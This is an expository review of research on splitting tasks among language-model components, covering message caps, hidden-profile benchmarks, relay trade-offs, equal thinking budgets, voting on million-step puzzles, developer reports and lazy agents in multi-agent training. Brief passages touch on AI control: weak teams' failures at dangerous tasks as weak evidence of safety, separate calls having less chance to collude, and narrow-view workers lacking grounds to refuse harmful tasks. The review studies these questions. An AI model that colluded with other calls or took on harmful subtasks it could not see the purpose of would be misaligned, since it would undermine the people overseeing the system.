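A component can leave the decisive fact out of a message even when there is room for it. In the harder connector task, teams that discussed the case in turns got 50 of 60 right with the 9B model and 53 with the 27B model. Chu and Shen traced every error to a fact missing from the messages. The same models answered those cases correctly when they had all the facts.

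The experimenters' advice was partly responsible for what looked like a failure of discussion. The speakers split the 64 tokens, which left 21 for the first one, and its instructions advised it to send at most two facts. It had three relevant facts, which would have fit in 19 tokens, but in most transcripts it left out the temperature requirement. When two senders chose their facts separately, with 32 tokens each and advice to send up to four, both models' teams got all 60 cases right.

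Teams leave out even more when they don't know that their members have different information. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, tasks in which the shared facts favour a wrong option, as in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's choice among four candidates. According to *Consilience* (2026), a review of such studies with people found that groups spend much more time on shared facts than on facts only one member has. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks.

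In one task, four components have to choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City has well-supplied hotels and lies across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. On these shared facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice. But one component knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill, reached by its driveway. No private fact is enough on its own to show this, and the component that holds it may not see why it is relevant.

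To make the benchmark larger, Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 200 tasks. They kept the 57 that GPT-4.1 answered correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only one component's share, before any discussion. They added three tasks of their own and five from studies with people. Across 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single models with all the facts.

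On the three tasks that Li and colleagues designed, discussion raised the scores of GPT-4.1 teams from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% for a single model with all the information. Groups of people improved from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people with all the information. People closed more of the gap than GPT-4.1 did, but neither came close to closing it completely.

Each private fact in the evacuation task is one sentence long, so a team could pool all four in a few dozen words. Li and colleagues conclude that the models can combine the facts once someone mentions them, but fail to ask what others might know. A simple structured discussion protocol raised the scores substantially. Nobody had told the components that their information differed, so the low scores may be due more to what they assumed than to what they could do. An experimenter testing whether a team can divide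 a task should tell its members who holds what kind of evidence.

### Describing a scene in sixty words

The layout of a scene is harder to put into a message than a list of facts. In *Bridging Blind Spots With Words*, Chaudhuri and Ghosh (2026) gave two to six components one view each of the same scene. Each component saw the question but not the answer options, and sent one message of at most about 60 words. A listener that saw no pictures read the messages and chose an option. For the solo baseline, one copy of the same model saw all the views.

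The task tests communication only if no single view is enough to answer the question, so Chaudhuri and Ghosh used two large models, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B, to certify 10,007 questions. Each model tried every question with no picture, then with one view at a time and grey images in place of the others. If a model failed both ways, the researchers certified the question as needing several views for that model. About half of the questions fell into this group for each model, but across all three groups (no picture, one view, several views), the two models' classifications matched for only 60.9% of the questions.

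This disagreement affected the main result. Dividing the views lowered the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 10.0 percentage points on questions certified by the large Qwen model, but by only 2.2 points on questions certified by the InternVL model. A certifier keeps the questions that are hard for it, and these are probably also hard for a smaller model from the same family. Using two certifiers from different families at least makes such a bias visible, though a stronger model might still answer many of the "several views" questions from a single view.

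Chaudhuri and Ghosh tested five models with each set of questions. In nine of the ten comparisons, the divided team scored within four points of the solo baseline, and they conclude that restricting the components to short messages does little harm. The comparisons are weak evidence for this. They include questions that need only one view, and the solo baselines got just 29% to 39% right, when guessing among the four options would score 25%. If seeing all the views helps a model so little, dividing them is unlikely to lower its score much.

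The test of different word limits is more informative. With limits of 16, 60 and 128 words, Qwen3-VL-8B's teams scored 28.8%, 29.1% and 31.9%. Raising the limit from 16 to 60 words made almost no difference, so something other than length was limiting their scores.

To test whether better messages would help, Chaudhuri and Ghosh sampled eight sets of messages for each question and kept the set that made the listener most confident in the right answer. Accuracy rose to 58.9%, which they take as evidence that 60 words can carry the necessary information. But using the right answer to choose among eight tries can also raise accuracy by chance. Eight independent random guesses among four options would include the right one 90% of the time.

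One example shows a failure that a larger cap would not obviously fix. The task is to count the tennis courts in five aerial views, and the correct answer is two. One component reports a blue court, another reports a red one, and a third reports two green ones. These are the same two courts, whose colour looks different from different angles. The listener adds up the reports and is completely certain that there are four courts. Every message is accurate and within the limit, but none lets the listener tell that two descriptions refer to the same court.

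Chaudhuri and Ghosh also trained the speakers, rewarding the whole team when the listener favoured the right answer. When the training questions included some that the listener could answer without pictures, the messages shrank to an average of 29 words. Accuracy on questions that needed pictures fell to 27.2%, slightly below the 28.7% with untrained speakers. The speakers had apparently learned that the team often got its reward whether or not they described anything. Certifying the questions therefore matters in training as well as in testing.

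### How much information a summary carries

In all these experiments the cap counts tokens or words, but two models can put very different amounts of information into the same number of tokens. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He and Narayan (2025) study systems in which a small model, the compressor, summarises a long text and a larger model, the predictor, answers questions from the summary. They estimate the mutual information between the text and its summary, which is high when a summary fits its own text much better than other texts. For example, "The company reported its annual results" fits thousands of filings, while a sentence with the revenue and the date may fit only one.

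A Qwen-2.5 compressor with 7 billion parameters was 1.6 times as accurate as one with 1.5 billion. Its summaries were 4.6 times as concise and contained 5.5 times as much information per token. If these ratios can be combined, the larger model's summaries contained about 20% more information in less than a quarter of the length. A 64-token cap could therefore be ample for the 7B model but far too tight for the 1.5B model, even with the same evidence and recipient.

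He and Narayan found that this estimate, made without reference to any particular question, strongly predicts how well the whole system performs. It is useful for comparing compressors, but a high estimate doesn't show that a summary is sufficient to answer a given question. A summary that records every date in a contract may carry many bits about the contract and still omit the clause the predictor needs. To test divided work, an experimenter has to measure what the message reveals about the answer, as Chu and Shen do.

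### What a failure under a cap means

A team's failure under a cap has three possible causes, and only one depends on what the messages can carry. The table lists a check for each.

| Cause | Check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information lost | Calculate the best possible score from the permitted messages | Probability reports about connectors |
| Evidence not sent | Let a program send the relevant facts under the same cap | The missing temperature requirement |
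| Evidence not used | Give the reader all the evidence and see whether it still fails | The 1,024-entry table |

The experimenter needs all of these checks, because one failure can hide another. Suppose a team can't find the fault in the invoice program, and she sees that nobody mentioned the currency units. She adds "prices are whole cents" to the messages, and the team still fails. The sender had left out evidence that the reader couldn't have used anyway.

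In realistic tasks, nobody can calculate the best possible score, but the experimenter can write messages by hand that fit the cap. If the team succeeds with them, the cap was large enough. The planner problem applies here too, though, because the experimenter has seen all four files. If the team fails, the messages may have been poorly written. Only a proof like the ones from communication complexity can establish that no message would have worked.

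Information may be lost because of the message format rather than the cap. Ann and Ben needed only one-bit messages, but they lost the evidence because they had to state their preferred answers. Similarly, the hexadecimal table fitted under a cap that the labelled table exceeded. A failure is evidence that a task is hard to divide only if no format or speaking order would have let the necessary information through.

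A team's failure at a dangerous task is therefore weak evidence of safety. If weak models fail because they leave out information or misread each other's messages, someone might fix the problem with a better protocol or a larger reasoning allowance, without making any of the models more capable. HiddenBench teams improved when Li and colleagues changed only how the discussion was organised, and Chu and Shen's reader improved when it could reason at greater length.

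## Experiments that keep the plan and change what each component can see

Compared with a single model, a team of language models usually follows a plan, makes more calls, and shows each component less information. Any of these differences could explain a change in score. Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the plan from the effect of the narrower view by running the same tasks in three ways.

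The free agent is a single model that gets the whole task and decides how to do it. The other two setups use the same list of subtasks from a planner. The planned agent is a single model that sees everything, and the team is a chain of workers, each passing a short message to the next.

In ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, a task might be to put a heated egg in the fridge. The plan starts with an exploring phase, when the model may walk around and open cupboards but not pick anything up, followed by an executing phase, when it does the rest. When the planned agent starts executing, its context still contains everything it saw while exploring, while the team's executor gets only a report such as "egg 2, found at countertop 1".

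If the planned agent does worse than the free agent, the plan is the cause. The team could do worse than the free agent because of either the plan or the limited context. Only the comparison between the planned agent and the team isolates the effect of limiting context, because both follow the same plan.

### Clutter removed and information lost

A short relay helps the next worker by sparing it a lot of irrelevant text, and it hurts if something relevant is missing. Yu and colleagues express this trade-off as a formula. Let M be everything one worker has in its context, and let m be the relay it sends. The gain from sending m instead of M is

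G = H(M | m) − β·Δ(m)

H(M | m) is the amount of context information that the relay leaves out. Δ(m) is the information about the next subtask that the relay drops, which is zero for a sufficient message. The weight β stands for the strength of the model that reads the relay. Yu and colleagues assume that a strong model can ignore clutter, so it gains little when clutter is removed and loses more when a useful detail is removed with it.

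The formula comes from the information bottleneck, a 1999 method for compressing data while keeping what predicts some outcome. Each relay's score is the number of bits it repeats from the context minus β times the number of bits it provides about the next subtask, and lower is better. G is the score for passing on the whole context minus the relay's score.

Suppose a worker's context holds 10,000 bits and it sends a 100-bit relay that leaves out 40 bits the next worker needs. The relay removes 9,900 bits. With β = 200, the gain is 9,900 − 40 × 200 = 1,900, so the relay is better than the full context. With β = 300, the gain is 9,900 − 40 × 300 = −2,100, so the relay is worse.

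These quantities are measured in bits, though, and nobody has a rule for converting them into success rates. Yu and colleagues didn't measure β, and they judged how much a relay has to carry by looking at each task. The formula can therefore predict at most whether a team gains or loses, and whether the gain grows or shrinks as models get stronger. Even that is not entirely clear, because when a relay is sufficient, Δ is zero and β drops out, so a stronger model should gain as much as a weak one unless it also builds up less clutter.

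### The gains by task and model

Yu and colleagues ran five benchmarks with three models. The benchmarks were ALFWorld, WideSearch (filling in tables from the web), WebShop (buying a product that meets a description), WorkBench (office requests involving email, calendars and customer records) and TravelPlanner (planning trips of several days). The table shows the team's score minus the planned agent's, so +0.194 means the team scored 19.4 percentage points higher.

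| Task | What the relay has to carry | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Where the object is | +0.194 | +0.157 | +0.023 |
| WideSearch | Nothing | +0.079 | +0.063 | +0.028 |
| TravelPlanner, common sense | A list of cities | +0.011 | +0.183 | +0.028 |
| WebShop | Products, prices and options | +0.080 | +0.086 | −0.003 |
| TravelPlanner, hard constraints | Details of the entire trip | +0.017 | +0.161 | −0.233 |
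| WorkBench | Exact records and dates | −0.005 | −0.086 | −0.014 |

The signs of the differences fit the theory well. The team beat the planned agent with every model on benchmarks where the relay has little to carry. Where the relay has a lot to carry, the team either lost with every model or lost its advantage with the strongest one. But several of the differences are tiny. On WorkBench, −0.005 is one task out of 210 and −0.014 is three, and on ALFWorld, +0.023 is three tasks out of 134.

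The strongest model was also fairly weak. It had 27 billion parameters and was quantized, meaning its weights were rounded to 4-bit numbers, so that it could run on a single graphics card. The trend with capability is a reasonable guess based on three models from two developers, and much larger models may behave differently.

### How much of the gain repairs damage from the plan

The ALFWorld row looks different once the free agent is included. The table gives success rates with and without worked examples in the prompt.

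| Model | Worked examples | Free agent | Planned agent | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 36.6% | 17.2% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | yes | 67.9% | 48.5% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 50.7% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | yes | 85.1% | 67.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | no | 90.3% | 88.8% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | yes | 99.3% | 91.0% | 93.3% |

The reported gains come from the runs with worked examples, where the team never beat the free agent, so those runs give no reason to choose a team over a single model. In them, the plan made the single model worse, and the narrower contexts made up for some or all of the loss. Without examples, the team's gains over the planned agent were +0.373, +0.179 and +0.007, and the two weaker models also did better as a team than as a free agent.

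Dividing the context improved the weak models' results, but the team of 7B models still finished only 54.5% of the tasks, while the 27B model alone finished 90.3%.

To test what separate contexts contribute, Yu and colleagues gave a single agent the workers' instructions and had it follow them in one shared context. On ALFWorld, its success rate was lower than the free agent's by 6.8 points with the weakest model, 5.9 with the middle one and 19.4 with the strongest. On WebShop, it was 5.0 and 8.3 points lower with the two weaker models and 1.9 points higher with the strongest. They conclude that the team's gains come from isolating the contexts, since the plan alone mostly lowers the success rate.

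That seems right, but the baseline is also sensitive to how a single agent receives its plan. This agent and the planned agent both had the workers' subtasks and a full view of the work. Without worked examples, this agent scored 70.9% and the planned agent 88.8% with the 27B model, while with the 7B model they scored 29.8% and 17.2%. The way an agent receives a plan can therefore matter about as much as dividing the context does.

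Another ablation removed information from the relays. On ALFWorld, the explorer's report omitted the object's location and state, which it was mainly meant to convey. The success rate fell by only 1.5, 1.5 and 5.2 points, or two, two and seven tasks, presumably because the executor could find the object itself. ALFWorld gives no component private evidence, so a team can succeed there with a nearly useless relay. On WebShop, GPT-4o-mini dropped 7.8 points and the 27B model 1.0 when the relay contained only the product's name.

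### Two losses that a longer relay would not have fixed

Hiding the budget from the workers who choose flights, rooms and restaurants partly explains the largest loss in the study, −0.233 on TravelPlanner's hard constraints. Yu and colleagues gave the budget only to the step that assembles the itinerary. In one task, a customer wants three days in Tucson for at most $1,400. The planned agent, which could see the budget, stayed within it, while the team, running the same 27B model, planned a trip for $1,599. The workers could not have relayed the budget to each other because none of them had it. Including it in their instructions might have removed a good part of the gap.

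The same request shows where GPT-4o-mini's gain of +0.161 came from. Its planned agent left the accommodation blank for both nights, so the plan failed before the cost check. The team filled in every slot, and the total happened to be low enough. Weak models seem to lose track of long jobs more easily than short ones, and narrow contexts do help with that.

One WorkBench request is to create a task due "next Friday" if a website had more than ten visits on any day since mid-September. The current date is Thursday, 30 November, and the correct deadline is 8 December. The planned agent succeeded with both GPT-4o-mini and the 27B model. In the teams, a reader looks up information and fills in a form, and a writer acts on it. GPT-4o-mini's reader worked out the right date but tried to create the task itself. The software blocked the attempt because only the writer may create tasks, and the reader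 then reported that no action was possible. The 27B model's reader entered 1 December on the form, which the writer had instructions to trust.

Yu and colleagues count both failures as information lost in the relay. In one, the form had a field for a date but none for the customer's own words, and two more words would have let the writer notice the mistake. The format caused this loss, as it did with the preferred answers in chained parity, so a larger message cap alone would not have prevented it. The other failure was a misunderstanding about permissions.

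### Equal thinking budgets

Yu and colleagues give teams and single agents the same number of steps, but the amount of thinking in a step can vary widely. They cite an experiment that limits thinking directly. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. Prompts and final answers didn't count toward the limit.

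Their theoretical argument resembles Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's theorem and also applies only to ideal reasoners. A single agent with the full context could write itself the same messages the team would send and then make the same decision, so the best possible single agent is at least as good as the best possible team.

The tests used two sets of questions that chain several facts together, such as who was mayor of the city where a company's founder was born. The models apparently had to answer from memory, so every component had the same facts available. The table gives average accuracy across both question sets and four models (Qwen3-30B, a 70B version of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro).

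| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Chain of workers | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The chain is the fairest test of a narrower context. A planner divides the question into steps, each worker gets an equal share of the token budget, and another call combines the results. At budgets of 500 tokens or more, the chain did worse than the single agent on average, usually by about four points. Debate nearly matched the single agent when the budget was large.

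With a thinking allowance of 100 tokens, the teams were clearly ahead. Tran and Kiela set this result aside because the models produce no useful reasoning with so few tokens. The teams may also have been ahead because text that a worker writes for others can serve as reasoning without counting as thinking. This would help a team most when its allowance is tiny.

Tran and Kiela report that the single agent was the best system, or statistically indistinguishable from the best, at every larger budget. Their test is lenient because they treat two systems as tied whenever their 95% confidence intervals overlap, even though such results can still differ significantly. For example, with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder questions at 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%. On these results, teams have no general advantage at equal budgets, though a particular team may still have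 one with a particular model.

The budgets were also only upper limits. In an analysis of 1,175 questions with a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged about 260 tokens of visible reasoning as a single agent and 530 as a chain, yet the chain did worse. When Tran and Kiela told the single agent to list the ambiguities in the question and choose an interpretation before answering, the Gemini models often did better, apparently because they had been ending their reasoning too early.

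On those 1,175 questions, only the single agent was right in 124 cases, and only the chain was right in 72. The chain considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to an answer that the single agent did not find. It also drifted from the question more often. In 23 of the 124 cases, the right answer appeared in the chain's reasoning but not in its final answer.

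Tran and Kiela then damaged the text to test whether a chain copes better than a single agent when the text is hard to read. They used Qwen3-30B with 1,000 thinking tokens. The single agent was ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the chain was clearly ahead at 70%. Masking tokens gave a similar result. When they deleted 70% of the tokens, the single agent kept a small lead. It also stayed ahead throughout when they added irrelevant sentences on similar subjects, so a longer context was not enough to make the chain better in these tests. If both systems received the same damaged text, the chain can't have had more information, so where it won, it must have made better use of what was left.

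### Sub-questions in separate contexts

Researchers first tried separate contexts with language models to find out whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023) compared three methods. In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in one context. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes sub-questions and answers them in the same context. In factored decomposition, it answers each sub-question in a fresh context and then combines the answers, much as Ought's participants did in Mosaic.

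One of the tests by Radhakrishnan and colleagues used prompts that push the model towards a particular answer. Factored decomposition scored higher on faithfulness than chain-of-thought decomposition and plain chain of thought. A likely reason is that the fresh context contains only the sub-question, so the component answering it never receives whatever pushes the model towards an answer. The order of the other two methods depended on the test. The researchers ranked chain-of-thought decomposition above plain chain of thought by rescaling the measures and averaging them, and a different weighting could reverse that order.

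The model also sometimes wrote a sub-question that nobody could answer without the rest of the conversation. For example, it might ask "When did he move there?" without saying who or where. In such cases, the planner leaves out information that it has and the worker needs, even though no message cap prevents the planner from including it.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues had each model write a few sub-questions. Later experiments divided tasks much further. Giving every worker the same question can avoid badly written sub-questions.

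### A million moves, one at a time

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with slightly more.

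Each call to the model receives only the rules, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns one move and the resulting position, which go to the next call. There are 3²⁰ possible positions, because each of the 20 disks can be on any of three pegs and the order on a peg is fixed. A position therefore takes 20 × log₂ 3 ≈ 32 bits. One more bit records whether the previous move involved the smallest disk. A 33-bit message is therefore sufficient, regardless of how many moves came before.

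A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves would make about a thousand mistakes here, so Meyerson and colleagues let several calls vote on every move. The system keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other. If each call is right with probability p, and all mistakes are the same mistake, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 99.9% and k = 2, each move goes wrong about once in a million times, and the chance of finishing without an error is about 35%. With k = 3, each move goes wrong about once in a billion times, and the chance rises to 99.9%. A puzzle with a thousand times as many moves would need only k = 4. The number of votes per move grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so high reliability takes few extra votes as long as each call makes a single move. If one call had to make 10,000 moves, it would get them all right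 about once in 22,000 tries, and voting would be useless.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, with k = 3. They threw away any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format. Answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, apparently because the model repeats itself once its reasoning goes wrong. With at least three calls per move, the system made over three million calls and solved the puzzle without an error.

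The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which was nearly true. In two runs on 10,000 sampled moves, no move was wrong both times. But move 10,241 needed 18 votes. Some calls read one of the stacks upside down, mistook disk 14 for its top disk, and put disk 13 on it. The system counts the move and the new position together, and the wrong answers gave different positions for the stack, so their votes were split. If one wrong answer is more likely than the right one at even a single move, more votes make the error more certain. The next worker can't correct it because it has no history to compare the position with.

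As a baseline, *LEAD* (2026) uses the same kind of one-step calls for the Towers of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of n pieces have to swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The method suits both puzzles because the current position contains everything each call needs. But in the invoice program, a worker that sees only the latest change has no information about which units the other files require.

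Above all, Meyerson and colleagues supplied the method. The prompt tells every worker to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The worker only has to work out which disks are on top. The result shows that a million weak components can carry out a very long procedure, but because of the planner problem, it can't show that they can solve a hard problem. Carrying out a long procedure matters if the procedure is easy to find, and this one is, since models suggest it more often than any other when no method is given.

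Meyerson and colleagues excluded models with access to tools, so the "multi-agent advantage" they report is relative to a single model that has to write out every move. They acknowledge that a program of a few lines also solves the puzzle, and a single model allowed to write code would finish in seconds.

In a smaller experiment, GPT-4.1 mini multiplied large numbers, and the components had to find the decomposition themselves. Some calls proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated up to a fixed depth. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers, which was better than a single call. This is closer to genuine decomposition because no outsider wrote the plan. But the first call receives the entire problem, long multiplication is a standard textbook method,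 and the single call used far less computation.

Meyerson and colleagues argue that this kind of system would be safer than one very capable model because each call has a narrow job that people can audit, small models can do most of the work, and separate calls have less opportunity to collude. But the narrow view also makes the system less safe in one way. A call that sees only one move has no information about what the moves are for, and so no basis for refusing a harmful task.

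### What developers report

Some companies that sell AI agents have published their reasons for sharing more or less context between components. Their figures are self-reported and mostly come from internal tests, so they are weaker evidence than the experiments, but they cover larger models and longer jobs.

*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (June 2025), by Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argues against dividing work among agents. In Yan's example, one agent builds the background for a copy of the game Flappy Bird and another builds the bird. The first misunderstands and makes a background that looks like Super Mario, the second makes a bird that moves the wrong way, and a third has to combine them. Giving both agents the original request helps with the misunderstanding, but they may still choose different visual styles because neither sees what the other is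 doing. Yan concludes that agents should share their full histories, and that one agent working through the job in sequence is usually best.

He also described an earlier practice in which a large model explained a code change in words and a small model rewrote the file. The small model often misread the instructions because of slight ambiguities. Developers now mostly let one model decide on the change and make it.

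Anthropic described its research system a day later. A lead agent splits a question among several subagents, which search in parallel and report back. According to theaiengineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, the company reported that the system outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on an internal evaluation. It also reported that the system uses about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and that token use alone explains 80% of the variation in performance. The gain may therefore come largely from extra computation, which Tran and Kiela's budgets control for.

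A subagent in this system uses tens of thousands of tokens in its work and reports back in 1,000 to 2,000, according to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a third-party summary. Anthropic considered the design a poor fit for jobs in which all agents need the same context, including most coding. Its later guide, *Building multi-agent systems*, recommends a separate context when a subtask produces more than 1,000 tokens that are mostly irrelevant to the main job. In the guide's example, one agent reads a customer's entire order history and the main agent receives only the 50 to 100 tokens it needs. Yu and colleagues expect a team to gain in this kind of case, where there is a lot of irrelevant text to remove and little useful information to lose.

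Yan revised his position in April 2026 in *Multi-Agents*, which reports that some teams now work well, provided that only one agent makes changes and the others advise. One of these advisers is a reviewer that checks Devin's code. It finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe, and works best with none of the coding agent's context. Yan's explanation is that a model reasons less well after hours of accumulated text, and that a reviewer without the instructions is more likely to question them. The reviewer can also look up whatever it needs in the code, so it loses little by starting without that context. The coding agent still has to decide which of the reported bugs to fix, because only it has the user's request.

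Cognition does the opposite in another arrangement, where a cheaper model can call a stronger one for help. Yan found it best to send the stronger model the entire context with a broad question such as "what should I do?", because the cheaper model might leave out something important if it chose what to send. This worked well when both models were among the strongest available, but it didn't really work when the cheaper model was Cognition's own SWE-1.5, which was bad at recognising when it needed help. This is some evidence that a weak component can't manage a strong one through well-chosen questions, though Yan thinks training could fix the problem.

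Cognition also lets one Devin manage a large job by splitting it among others. Yan reports that managers tended to give overly detailed instructions about unfamiliar code, and acted as if the other agents had the same information they did. Agents didn't pass on discoveries that were important to the others unless Cognition had specifically worked on that. He gives no success rates for these teams and doesn't compare them with a single Devin on the same jobs, so it is unclear how much splitting the work helps.

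## Training experiments in which one component takes over

Yan expects training could teach a weak component to ask a strong one better questions. But when components train together, one may learn to do everything while the others learn not to interfere. The team's score may not show this, because it depends only on the final result.

### The lazy-agent problem

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in reinforcement learning, where a program tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. In its example, two simulated football players are both rewarded for their team's goals, and one happens to become the better scorer. The team usually does worse when the other player shoots, so that player learns to avoid shooting and never gets the practice it needs to improve.

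Sunehag and colleagues ran into this when one network controlled both players and chose their actions jointly. Letting each player learn separately from the team's reward also worked badly, because a player would get rewards for things its teammate had done out of its sight. Their solution was to estimate the team's future reward as a sum with one term per player:

Q ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂)

Here h is what a player has seen and done so far, and a is its next action. The network learns from the team's reward alone, but each player chooses the action that maximizes its own term.

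This did much better on average across seven small maze tasks, but it didn't always prevent laziness. In a game called Fetch, two players earn points by picking up objects and carrying them back to a drop point. When the only route was a single narrow corridor, one player still became lazy. Using the same network weights for both players helped, because it made them behave identically in identical situations. With shared weights and a label telling each player its role, they learned the task perfectly.

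An idle component isn't always a problem, though. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) examines value decomposition in systems with a spare part. Suppose two components each look after one broken part, and the system runs if either part works. A running system earns 10, and each repair costs 2. The team gets 0 if neither component repairs its part, 8 if one does, and 6 if both do. A repair gains 8 if the other component does nothing and loses 2 if the other also repairs, for an average gain of 3. If the sum of the components' values is fitted equally to all four combinations, both learn to repair and the team gets 6. If a repair costs 6 instead, the average gain is −1, so neither repairs and the system stays broken. In both cases the best plan is for one component to repair its part and the other to do nothing.

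Later methods such as QMIX replace the sum with a more flexible combination. According to *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021), they still assume that what is best for each player is consistent with what is best for the team.

### A planner that does the reasoner's work

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports lazy agents among language models. The paper studies ReMA, an earlier system in which a planner and a reasoner take turns on a maths problem. The planner is supposed to break the problem down and monitor progress, while the reasoner does the calculations. Both are the same model with different instructions. Training rewards only the final answer, and every turn gets the same credit.

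After training, the reasoner often sent a blank reply or copied the planner. In one problem, the task was to count the arrangements of the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner accounted for the two Ls but not the two Es, so it calculated 7!/2! = 2,520 instead of 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. The reasoner sent a blank reply, the planner sent a message that they were finished, and the reasoner repeated 2,520.

A team trained with Zhang and colleagues' own method got this problem right. The planner suggested the standard formula and asked which letters were repeated. The reasoner found both pairs and calculated 1,260, and the planner then only summarised the solution. One component still did nearly all the work, this time the reasoner, although Zhang and colleagues present the exchange as collaboration.

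To measure how much each component contributed, Zhang and colleagues adapted a method called attention suppression. It works as follows:

1. Take a conversation and choose one message.
2. Record the probabilities the model gives to possible tokens in the next message.
3. Block all attention to the chosen message, in every layer and attention head, so the model can't retrieve anything from it.
4. Record the probabilities again and calculate how far they have moved.

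The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the message doesn't change the probabilities and close to zero if it barely affects them. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the model gives them 90% and 10% with the message but 50% each without it. The divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits.

The table shows the results on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, for teams built on a model with 7 billion parameters.

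| Team | Correct | Influence on the next message |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0% | Both components substantial |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4% | Planner dominates |
| Trained with ReMA, prompted not to give trivial replies | 75.6% | Smaller gap, but reasoner still weaker than before training |
| Trained with the full new method | 78.4% | Both components grow during training |

The first two scores differ by only three problems, too few to reveal that one component had almost stopped contributing. The average over seven maths benchmarks would have been even more misleading, because it rose from 50.2% for the untrained team to 52.0% for the ReMA team, even though the reasoner's influence fell almost to zero during ReMA training. Comparison with a single model trained by itself, which averaged 55.1%, would have raised suspicion. With more training, ReMA's reward collapsed to zero after about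 150 steps, but the planner had taken over well before then.

The prompt in the third row included two instructions: the reasoner must not send blank replies, and the planner must leave the final calculation to the reasoner. This narrowed the gap, but the gain of six problems over ordinary ReMA training is small enough to be due to chance.

A message cap would not have forced these two components to share the work, because both receive the whole problem. A tight cap might even make them share less of it, since the finished answer is about the shortest useful message the planner can send.

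### Why training favoured short conversations

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to how ReMA weights each turn. In training, the team attempts every question several times. The training method makes the turns of better-than-average attempts more likely and the turns of worse ones less likely. To keep long conversations from having too much weight, ReMA divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the attempt:

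g = Z / T

Z is the raw contribution of a turn, T is the number of turns, and g is how strongly that turn changes the model. Consider two attempts that begin in the same way and earn the same reward, one with a total of T_S turns and a longer one with T_L. Their theorem compares the sizes of the two changes:

size of g_S / size of g_L = (T_L / T_S) / κ

where κ is the size of the long attempt's raw contribution divided by that of the short one. If the attempts have two and six turns and equal raw contributions, the short one changes the model three times as much. The long one would need a raw contribution three times as large to catch up.

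A planner that solves the problem in its first message can end the conversation early. Zhang and colleagues found that in the first 20 training steps, attempts with blank or copied replies had fewer turns on average. The model therefore learned more from these attempts, when they were correct, than from correct attempts with a real exchange.

But the same formula applies to wrong answers. A short wrong attempt also changes the model more than a long one, so training should discourage short failures more strongly. Zhang and colleagues claim that the model is penalised less for short failures, which doesn't seem to follow from their theorem. If short and long attempts succeeded equally often, the stronger reward for short successes and the stronger penalty for short failures would roughly cancel. The explanation therefore also requires short attempts to do better than average early in training,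 which is plausible because a long conversation offers more chances to go wrong.

The theorem also doesn't explain why the planner took over rather than the reasoner. The planner probably took over because it runs first and already has everything it needs to solve the problem.

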